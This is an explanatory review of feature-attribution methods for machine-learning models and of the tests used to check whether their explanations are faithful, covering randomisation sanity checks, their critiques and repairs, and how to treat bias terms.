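# Whether post-hoc attribution explanations can be trusted: how the tests work and what they found

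## What attribution methods compute and what "correct" could mean

Feature attribution is a way of explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. An attribution method, or explainer, takes a trained model and one input and scores each feature of that input by how much it contributed to the model's output. The features may be the pixels of an X-ray, the entries on a loan application or the words of a review. The set of scores is called the attribution, and for an image it is usually shown as a heat map over the picture. The methods discussed here are post-hoc, meaning that they are applied after training and leave the model unchanged.

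A user wants to know which parts of the input led to an output. Developers often ask because they are looking for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but aren't a proper reason for it. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known case from 2016, in which an image classifier separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A developer who sees a heat map highlighting the snow can catch the problem in time. If the model relies on the snow but the heat map highlights the animal, the heat map is worse than none, because it gives the developer a reason to stop looking.

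Few users have a good way of catching that error. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project with explanation tools. Feature attribution was the most popular type of method, with 24 users, and 18 respondents wanted explanations for debugging. Fifteen did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Eight had either assumed that their explanations reflected the model or not evaluated whether they did.

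### The main families of methods

An attribution has to assign a number to each of a model's $d$ input features to explain a single output. Wang and colleagues point out that this problem has infinitely many solutions, so every method needs a further rule for picking one.

The simplest rule is the **gradient**. Feature $i$ gets the score $\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output $f$ changes when that feature changes slightly. **Gradient times input** multiplies this rate by the feature's value, giving $x_i \, \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. The two differ even for a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i \beta_i x_i + b$. The gradient is $\beta_i$ for every input, while gradient times input is $\beta_i x_i$, the amount the feature adds to this output.

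**Guided Backpropagation** modifies the ordinary gradient calculation. Many networks contain ReLUs, units that pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. The ordinary calculation works backward from the output to the input and blocks the signal at every ReLU whose input was negative. Guided Backpropagation also blocks every backward signal that is itself negative. As a result, Wang and colleagues note, it cannot show evidence against the predicted class.

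**Grad-CAM** is a method for image networks that traces the class score back only to the last convolutional layer. That layer outputs small maps $A_1, \dots, A_K$, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. For each map, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the map's positions to get a weight $\omega_k$, then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \omega_k A_k)$. The result marks a coarse region and does not score single pixels.

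**Integrated Gradients** compares the input with a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "feature absent", such as a black image. It adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness, and they depend heavily on the baseline. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a small network on artificial data in which the outcome was $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, with $X_2$ averaging 2. If the network has learned this rule perfectly and $X_2$ is exactly 2, the gradient for $X_2$ is 1, while Integrated Gradients gives 2 from a baseline of zero and 0 from a baseline of average values. All three numbers are correct,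 because the output rises by 1 per unit of $X_2$, and the feature adds 2 compared with zero and nothing compared with a typical case.

The remaining methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. **Occlusion** replaces one feature with its baseline value and records the drop, $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$. **LIME** makes many altered copies $z$ of the input, with some features switched off, and fits a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, to the outputs:

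$$\min_g \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,[f(z) - g(z)]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ favours copies close to the original, $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated models, and the coefficients of $g$ serve as the scores.

**Shapley values** come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Then

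$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. Put into words: add the features one at a time, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all possible orders. SHAP is the usual name for a group of methods that compute or estimate these values. One of them, KernelSHAP, does so with a regression like LIME's under a special choice of weights.

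The formula does not define what it means for a feature to be absent. Marginal versions replace absent features with values drawn without regard to the features still present, while conditional versions draw values consistent with those features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent.

A last family learns a mask, a selection of features to keep, by optimisation.

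### One function, several answers

Consider a model with two on-off features and the rule $f = x_1$ OR $x_2$. The output is 1 if at least one feature is on. The input is (1,1), and the baseline is (0,0).

Occlusion switches off $x_1$. The output stays at 1 because $x_2$ is still on, so $x_1$ scores 0, and $x_2$ scores 0 for the same reason. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can be switched on. Switching on $x_1$ first raises the output from 0 to 1, so $x_1$ scores 1. Switching it on second leaves the output at 1, so it scores 0. The average is 1/2 for each feature.

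A third option is to measure what a feature does alone, starting from the baseline, which gives $f(1,0) - f(0,0) = 1$. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by this choice. "Pure" effects measure a feature with all others absent, "full" effects measure it with all others present, and Shapley values are "partial" effects that lie in between.

The table compares OR with AND, which outputs 1 only if both features are on. Gradients need smooth functions, so OR becomes $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ and AND becomes $x_1x_2$. For LIME, each feature switched off halves a copy's weight, and there is no penalty term.

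| Method | Score of each feature, OR | Score of each feature, AND |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| Feature alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| LIME | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Every entry follows from the method's definition. Occlusion measures whether a feature is necessary given the rest, and the "feature alone" score measures whether it is sufficient by itself. Under OR, each feature is sufficient but neither is necessary. Shapley values average the two scores, so they are the same for OR and AND at this input. "Importance" has no single meaning that would determine which row is right. The scores also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show that, for AND, Integrated Gradients moves from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1) when the baseline becomes (1,0). They conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

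### How often methods disagree

The differences are large on real models. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They also compared six methods on tabular, text and image models. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for several predictions.

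On news sentences, the team took each method's top 11 words and counted how many had the same rank in both methods of a pair. For most pairs, the share was below a tenth. The highest and lowest agreement both occurred on images. LIME and KernelSHAP scored patches of the image, and their rank correlation was 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) scored individual pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001.

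On COMPAS, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity to small changes, while the other two measure contributions to the output. Koenen and Wright repeated the COMPAS comparison, found the same disagreement, and attributed it mainly to the methods measuring different effects and much less to some explanations being worse than others.

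Later theory supports them. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* (Laberge and Ahmad, 2026) divides the features into groups and proves that interactions between the groups cause the disagreements. Without such interactions, one explanation is best by every faithfulness metric. For example, if we drop the interaction term $-x_1x_2$ from the OR function, every method in the table gives each feature a score of 1. Herbinger and colleagues add statistical dependence between features as a second cause. Neither result solves the problem for a user whose model has many interactions.

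*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) finds partial agreement between SHAP and LIME on credit-risk models. The two methods share eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranks eleventh under SHAP. These rankings are for the model as a whole, so they provide little evidence of how much the methods differ on any one applicant.

Practitioners have no settled way of choosing between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed people such explanations in an online study, in 86% of the responses people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

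### Three kinds of ground truth

To call an attribution wrong, and not merely different, a tester needs a right answer to hold it against. Researchers have used three:

- **Model truth** is what the trained model computes from its inputs.
- **Data truth** is the set of features with a statistical relation to the label.
- **Human annotation** is whatever people marked as relevant.

Suppose the wolf classifier uses only the snow. Model truth is then the snow, while data truth is both the snow and the animal, since both are associated with the label in the training photographs. Annotators outline the animal. A heat map of the snow is therefore correct by model truth, incomplete by data truth and wrong by the annotators' outlines. Model truth can also include features that data truth excludes. For example, a model may benefit from a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the label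 but cancels noise in another feature.

A developer looking for shortcuts in a model needs model truth. Data truth matters more to people who want explanations to help them understand patterns in their data, as 20 of the 34 people surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues did. For them, a feature that only cancels noise could be misleading.

Human annotation is the most doubtful of the three as a test of a method. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons the model never used, which they consider possibly the worst case. They argue that people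 cannot assess faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human labels also fail as a test because they record what the model should have done, and a method has to explain the model's mistakes too.

Measuring whether explanations help people at their work does not show whether the explanations are correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the tool than without it, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached its output.

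Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations. When a heat map looks odd, the explainer may have failed or the model may have a real flaw, and a person looking at the heat map cannot tell which. They write that ground truth is lacking because establishing it would require knowing the model's internal reasoning.

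A developer can read every weight of a network and run it on any input, but millions of weights do not show in readable form which features the output depended on. Testing every combination of features is also infeasible, because $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact Shapley values at about 20 features, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176. Most of the test inputs would also be unlike anything in the training data, and the network's behaviour on them is a poor guide to how it treats real photographs. Even a complete table of outputs would not settle how to define importance, as the OR example shows.

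One solution is to test attribution methods on models small enough that the tester knows in advance how they use their features. *XAI-Units* (2025) does this with handcrafted models. A method that passes on these models may not work on a large trained network, where researchers rely on indirect tests instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes these tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and it calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

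### Three meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" is confusing in this literature because it has three unrelated uses. A *bias term* is a constant that a network adds to a weighted sum, the $b$ in $Wx + b$. It belongs to no input feature, so any method that tries to divide the whole output among the features has difficulty accounting for it.

A method can also be biased, systematically favoring certain features or patterns regardless of what the model does. For example, Guided Backpropagation misses negative evidence in every network because of the rule it uses.

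Finally, people call a model biased when it depends on something it should not, such as a defendant's race or the snow behind a wolf in a photo. Users hope attributions will expose this kind of bias, but the attribution method can hide it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that SHAP can spread credit between a protected attribute and the features correlated with it, which hides discrimination behind proxies that look harmless. The extent of this effect depends on how the method fills in absent features. Herbinger and colleagues show that conditional SHAP values pick up such correlations, while marginal SHAP values do not.

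## Testing explanations on networks with random weights or random labels

An attribution that reflects what a network has learned should change when the learning is gone. A tester can check this on a network of any size without knowing the correct attribution. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two randomisation tests on the idea and ran them on the gradient, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and several related methods. ("Saliency map" is another name for an attribution displayed over an image.)

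### The two tests

In the first test, the tester computes an attribution for an image on the trained network, replaces some or all of the weights with random numbers, computes the attribution again for the same image and measures how similar the two maps are. Adebayo and colleagues did this in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they re-initialised the top layer, which produces the class scores, then the layer below it as well, and so on until no learned weights remained. In independent randomisation, they re-initialised one layer at a time and left the others as trained, which shows how much the attribution depends on that layer.

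For the second test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 8, and trained a new network of the same design until it got more than 95% of the shuffled training labels right. A network can only do this by memorising, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared explanations of the same test images from this network and from one trained on the true labels. They give the example of a model that reads CT scans. If its explanations stay the same when it is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they don't explain how scans relate to diagnoses. This test takes more computing than the first because it requires training a second network. Dembinsky and colleagues note that some later testers shuffle only some of the labels.

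The team ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and on small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They randomised Inception v3 in 17 blocks. They ran the label test only on the small networks.

The team used four measures of similarity:

- **Spearman rank correlation with signs** ranks the pixels by score in each map and correlates the ranks.
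- **Spearman rank correlation of absolute values** does the same after dropping the signs, so that strong evidence against a class counts the same as strong evidence for it.
- **SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares small patches of two images by their averages, their contrast and their pattern. Identical images score 1.
- **HOG similarity** correlates histograms of gradients, which summarise the direction of the edges in each region of a map.

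To calibrate the measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with maps of pure noise. Each of the four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

### Guided Backpropagation and the edge detector

The gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially under both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues count them as passing. Guided Backpropagation hardly changed on any of the networks, however many layers were random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. For a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps with trained weights and with completely random ones. On the digits, Guided Backpropagation changed somewhat when the labels were random, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

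The maps that changed little after randomisation looked like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, but given a photograph of a bird, it outlines the bird. A viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird will mistake that outline for an explanation.

A small calculation by Adebayo and colleagues shows where the edges can come from. Take a network with a single 3-by-3 filter $w$ that slides over a grey image $x$, followed by ReLUs whose outputs the network adds up. The gradient for a pixel $p$ is

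$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{q \in N(p)} a_q\,w_{q-p}$$

where $N(p)$ is the 3-by-3 block of positions around $p$, $w_{q-p}$ is the filter weight that links pixel $p$ to position $q$, and $a_q$ is 1 if the ReLU at $q$ is on and 0 if it is off. In a uniform region, the neighbouring ReLUs are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same score. At an edge the pattern of on and off differs, and the score stands out. This happens for random values of $w$ too, because it is a consequence of the sliding filter. For deep networks, the team cites a theoretical analysis by Weili Nie and colleagues (2018), who found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

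### Integrated Gradients and the sign of the scores

Whether Integrated Gradients and gradient times input passed depended on how similarity was measured. On Inception v3, their signed rank correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, following the same curve as the plain gradient, which had passed. But the maps stayed similar by absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG, and the bird in the example photograph was still recognisable after several blocks had been randomised.

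This happens because both methods multiply a gradient by the input, or by the input's difference from a baseline. The background pixels of an MNIST digit are zero, so with a zero baseline they score zero whether the network is trained or random. Randomising the weights scrambles the signs and sizes of the scores on the digit, but its outline remains visible. For a linear model with random weights, the gradient is white noise, while Integrated Gradients gives a noisy copy of the input.

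Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly objected in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes the weight test if the tester keeps the signs of the attributions, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. This is a sound defence of the method, because the signs are part of the attribution and a black pixel compared with a black baseline contributes nothing. It is less help to a user who looks at a heat map of magnitudes, who could mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a genuine explanation.

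### The task can decide the verdict

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounds the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network's attribution may highlight the digit. A trained network's attribution should highlight it too, so the two maps can agree even if the method is working properly. ImageNet photographs often show one centred object and may have the same problem.

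They express this as a causal graph with four variables: the task $T$, the image $X$, the model $M$ (trained or random) and the resulting map $S$. Arrows run from $M$ and $X$ to $S$, because the map depends on both. Arrows also run from $T$ to $M$, because the model learned the task, and from $T$ to $X$, because the test images come from it. The tester wants the effect of $M$ on $S$, but the graph contains a second route between them, $M \leftarrow T \rightarrow X \rightarrow S$, known in causal inference as a back-door path. The standard remedy is to compare the maps separately for each task and then average:

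$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big]\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is the random one. The original test is the special case with only the standard task.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which a trained and a random network should produce different maps. In one, they deleted the bottom half of each digit with probability 1/2 and trained a network to say whether the digit was complete. On a complete digit, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and a random one. In another, some images contained a rectangle or a circle as well as a digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy, and the maps highlighted the object that each network was trained to identify.

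The third task used pairs of ImageNet pictures. One picture in each pair came from a group of five classes that included espresso, and the other came from a second group that included baboon. The correct label was always the class of the picture from the first group. After fine-tuning, the network reached about 77% accuracy. For an espresso paired with a baboon, Guided Backpropagation and the gradient both highlighted only the espresso. With a random network, or one that had not learned the pairing task, they highlighted both pictures.

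Yona and Greenfeld compared example maps for two methods by eye. This evidence is still enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model, because a single task on which the map depends on the weights disproves it. The earlier failures still hold, so a developer cannot tell from a Guided Backpropagation map of a single-object photograph whether the network has learned anything. But the method did find the right object in images with two candidates, which are closer to what someone looking for a shortcut would face.

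Results depend on the network as well as the task. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored by eye how much the maps changed for 15 detections. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, Integrated Gradients scored 5 and Guided Backpropagation only 1. The good result on EfficientDet-D0 is weak evidence about Guided Backpropagation because that network has no ReLUs, so the method's special rule for ReLUs never applies and it reduces to the ordinary gradient.

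### Noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between two kinds of test. They took 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image one after another with blurred patches, and recorded how fast the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the order in the weight test. Several versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) also did much better than those three. LRP passes the output score backward through the network and divides it among each unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions. Occlusion tests have faults too, since a partly blurred photograph is unlike the training data, but a complete reversal needs an explanation, and Binder and colleagues offer two.

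The first concerns the similarity measure. For two patches $A$ and $B$ from the same place in two maps, SSIM is

$$\frac{C_1 + 2m_A m_B}{C_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\times\frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{AB}}{C_2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

where $m$ stands for a patch's average, $\sigma^2$ for its variance and $\sigma_{AB}$ for the covariance, which is positive when the two patches are bright and dark in the same places. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the range of possible values.

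In the weight test, a low SSIM is a good result. The size of the first factor is never more than 1, because $2|m_A m_B| \le m_A^2 + m_B^2$. If the covariance is not negative, the second factor is smallest when the covariance is zero. The lowest achievable SSIM is therefore at most

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

With the customary $C_2 = 0.0009$ for values between 0 and 1, and a variance of 0.05 in each patch, the bound is about 0.009. A method can reach it just by producing unrelated maps, for example by ignoring the model and drawing new random pixels each time. Adebayo and colleagues had in effect already measured this in their calibration, where the average SSIM between a gradient map and noise was 0.0003.

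Binder and colleagues prove corresponding results for Spearman correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalised maps. The problem affects real methods because the gradients of deep ReLU networks vary so erratically between pixels that they resemble noise. The normalised squared difference between two unrelated maps that average zero is 2, and the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to that value after randomisation. Maps that are mostly noise would get this score, but so would maps that track the weights closely, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

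### Trained lower layers limit the change

The second explanation is that randomising only some layers leaves part of the trained network intact. Suppose the tester randomises the upper layers and leaves the lower ones as trained. The network is then $f(x) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R)$, where $\phi$ is the lower part and $g$ is the upper part with random weights $\theta_R$. If $\phi$ does not respond to some pixel, the output cannot respond to it either, for any $g$. A faithful method must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after the randomisation, so the two maps agree there, and a method could lower their similarity only by being less faithful.

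Binder and colleagues illustrate this with VGG-16, an image classifier. They left the layers up to the twelfth unchanged, randomised the rest with five different seeds and computed LRP maps. Throughout, the maps still showed a lake surface and a lawn as irrelevant, and the outline of a fish and the features of a face remained prominent.

The same holds for strong signals. Suppose one group of units in the last trained layer has activations at least $K$ times as large as those of another group, and the next layer's weights are random with mean zero. If the larger group's total contribution to a unit is positive, the probability that the smaller group's total exceeds it is at most

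$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|X_L|}{|X_S|}}\right)$$

where $|X_L|$ and $|X_S|$ are the sizes of the groups with large and small activations. For groups of equal size and $K = 5$, this comes to about 6%. The regions that activated the trained layers strongly will therefore usually dominate the output of the random layers too.

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, preserve even more. In ResNet-34, a network built around them, the class scores before and after randomising a single layer were clearly correlated. If randomising a layer barely changes the network, the explanation should not change much either.

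This argument applies only while some layers keep their trained weights. It does not explain the bone X-ray result, where the Guided Backpropagation map persisted even with every weight random. Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the test, that a change in the weights should change the explanation. They conclude that the similarity score can show whether randomisation affects a method, but should not be used to rank the methods it does affect. In the 2023 conference version of the paper, they also warn against relying on any single test and suggest that randomising from the bottom up might avoid part of the problem.

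### Repairs to the weight test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two modified tests in the workshop paper *Sanity Checks Revisited*. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström et al., 2024) gives a fuller account.

Smooth MPRT (Model Parameter Randomisation Test) reduces noise by averaging attributions over $N$ copies of the image, each with a little noise added. The tester does this for both the trained and the randomised network, then compares the averages. The scores settled at about $N = 50$. The tester randomises layers from the bottom up, so trained lower layers no longer affect the result. Averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad score considerably worse and barely affected Guided Backpropagation, as expected if noise had been improving the gradient methods' scores. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and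 from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of maps altogether. It measures the complexity $\xi$ of the attribution $e$ from the trained network and of the attribution $\hat e$ from a fully random one, and reports the relative increase:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

To get $\xi$, the tester sorts the scores into $B$ bins, and $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$. The reasoning is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so a faithful explanation of it should be more disordered. A method that always returns noise produces equally disordered explanations both times, so it shows no increase.

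Under this test, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, contrary to the 2018 result. Random attributions ranked lower than under the original test, but in some settings they still did slightly better than Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP. The measure can also miss changes in location because its bins record only how many pixels have each score. If a map moved to a different part of the image, the result could still be zero.

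Hedström and colleagues also evaluated each version of the test by checking whether its scores and rankings stayed stable under small disturbances of the images or the weights and changed under large ones. They combined the results into a reliability score between 0 and 1. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, the original test never came first, and the best score for any version was 0.74. Many of the differences between versions were within the margin of error. The repaired versions are improvements, but their rankings of attribution methods are still unreliable. The explanations from all ten attribution methods changed to some degree under randomisation, so all ten, including Guided Backpropagation, pass the yes-or-no standard that Binder and colleagues recommend.

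### The tests in recent work

Researchers still use the weight test widely, and some have taken the criticism into account. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations for satellite images, uses Efficient MPRT. It also uses SSIM to compare the attributions for two different classes. A low value again counts as good, so noisy attributions still have an advantage in that comparison. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomises the layers in all three orders (from the top, from the bottom and one at a time) and finds low correlations in each.

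*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) uses Spearman correlation and HOG similarity to compare maps before and after cascading randomisation. After all the layers of a vision transformer were randomised, the maps from one LRP version still had a Spearman correlation of 0.454 and a HOG similarity of 0.469 with the originals. Noise lowers Spearman correlation, as it does SSIM, so it cannot explain why the maps stayed too similar. The paper also compares the backward calculations themselves, by measuring how differently they distribute their weight over the possible paths through the network. By this measure, the calculation changed as much as one would expect for a fully random network. The method therefore does depend on the network's weights, but much of that dependence disappears when it condenses the calculation into one score per pixel. The paper accepts that the map, which is what a user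 sees, still fails the test.

The choice of measure can still reverse a test's result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a map built into a small network for medical images. Randomisation completely changed how the map ranked patches. Its rank correlation with the original was negative, and the top tenth of its patches overlapped with the original top tenth by 0.109, where chance would give 0.10. Yet the two maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure. The rankings are better evidence here because cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative scores.

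Two studies of weather models are more careful about what to compare. *GeoXplain* (2026) randomised the model Aurora from the output toward the input. The attributions weakened gradually but collapsed completely only when the randomisation reached the layers that first read the input, which fits the argument about trained lower layers. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) adds a control that the original test lacked. It computes Integrated Gradients for a trained model and for five random ones, and compares the random models' maps with each other as well as with the trained model's. Two random models have no learned weights in common, so whatever similarity their maps show must come from the input, the architecture and the method. The trained model's maps resembled the random ones less than the random ones resembled each other. That is much better evidence of a difference than a low correlation by itself, because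 maps of independent noise would be equally dissimilar in both comparisons. (The "dead salmon" argument, covered below with language models, uses untrained networks as a control in a similar way.)

### What passing and failing establish

A pass shows that the map depends on the weights in some way, but not that the model used the highlighted features. A generator of random pixels passes easily. Sarpong and Commey therefore call both tests necessary but not sufficient, and *GeoXplain* describes its own checks the same way. Among methods that pass, a lower similarity score is no reason to prefer one, because it may only mean that the method's maps are noisier.

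Failing the test is more informative than passing it, provided that the tester kept the signs of the attributions, used more than one similarity measure and randomised the whole network. If the maps still match, a user cannot learn from them what the network learned about images of that kind. The evidence supports that conclusion for Guided Backpropagation on ordinary photographs of a single object. It does not justify discarding the method for every task, because on the paired images the maps changed with the weights and highlighted the correct picture.

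## Networks whose correct attributions can be calculated, and the problem of the bias term

A tester can check whether an attribution's scores are right, and not just whether they depend on the weights, by using a model with a known formula. The formula is known either because someone set the weights by hand or because the design limits how the features combine. The tester can then get the model truth from the formula. Even with the simplest formula, $f(x) = wx + b$, the tester must still decide how to treat the bias term $b$.

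### The constant in a ReLU network

In a linear model the constant is the same for every input. In a ReLU network it varies. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 + 1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 4), \quad f = 3h_1 + 2h_2 - 1$$

At the input (1,1), the first unit is on and the second is off. As long as that pattern holds, $f = 3(2x_1 - x_2 + 1) - 1 = 6x_1 - 3x_2 + 2$, and the output is 5. Gradient times input gives the two features scores of 6 and −3, which sum to 3 because they leave out the constant 2. At (3,3) both units are on, and $f = 8x_1 - x_2 - 6$. The output is 15, the scores are 24 and −3, and the constant is now −6.

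In a ReLU network of any depth, each pattern of on and off units corresponds to a region of inputs where the output is a linear function plus a constant, and both change from region to region. The constant is the sum of all the biases in the network, each multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to it. At the input (3,3), the constant is $3 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot (-4) + 1 \cdot (-1) = -6$.

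Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019) found in *Bias Also Matters* that the bias part of the output helps a network to classify correctly. According to the 2024 review by Wang and colleagues, the bias part alone gave more than 30% accuracy on the test images of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, where guessing would give 1%. This is possible because the bias part depends on which units the image switches on, whereas a fixed constant would favour the same class every time. Gradient times input leaves out the bias part, so it discards information about the image.

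### Spreading, reporting or removing the constant

Wang, Zhou and Bilmes spread the constant over the inputs. Their algorithm starts at the output layer, divides that layer's bias among the units feeding into it, combines the shares with the previous layer's bias and repeats this until it reaches the input. They report that the resulting maps are easy to interpret and complement the gradient, which is more evidence that the maps are plausible than that they are faithful. Any such division also needs a rule that the function does not supply, since a formula such as $f = x_1 + x_2 + 2$ does not determine how much of the 2 belongs to $x_1$.

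Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, report the constant separately. They start from a ReLU network without biases, where multiplying the input by a positive number $k$ multiplies the output by $k$. Differentiating $f(kx) = k f(x)$ with respect to $k$ and setting $k = 1$ shows that gradient times input sums exactly to the output. A bias works like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so for a network with biases $b_j$

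$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

They also prove that a single map of the input cannot replace this longer list. A linear function of $d$ features has $d$ weights and a constant, but a map has only $d$ scores. So in general, no map can both keep the same scores throughout a linear region and let someone with the map and the input recover the output.

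Integrated Gradients does not satisfy the first of these. Srinivas and Fleuret's example is a function equal to $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of zero, $x_1$ and $x_2$ score 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5) but 10 and 6 at (4, 4), although $x_1$ has three times the weight of $x_2$ at both points. They call this counter-intuitive, but it is a fault only if the user wants sensitivity at the input. The scores are correct as contributions relative to the baseline, because the path from zero first crosses a region where $x_2$ has the larger weight.

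The separate list can also give odd results. For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so the full decomposition attributes the whole output to the constant 1 outside the ReLU and nothing to $x$. Integrated Gradients from zero attributes all of it to $x$, because $f(0) = 0$. The Integrated Gradients answer is more useful to someone who wants to know why the output is 1 and not 0.

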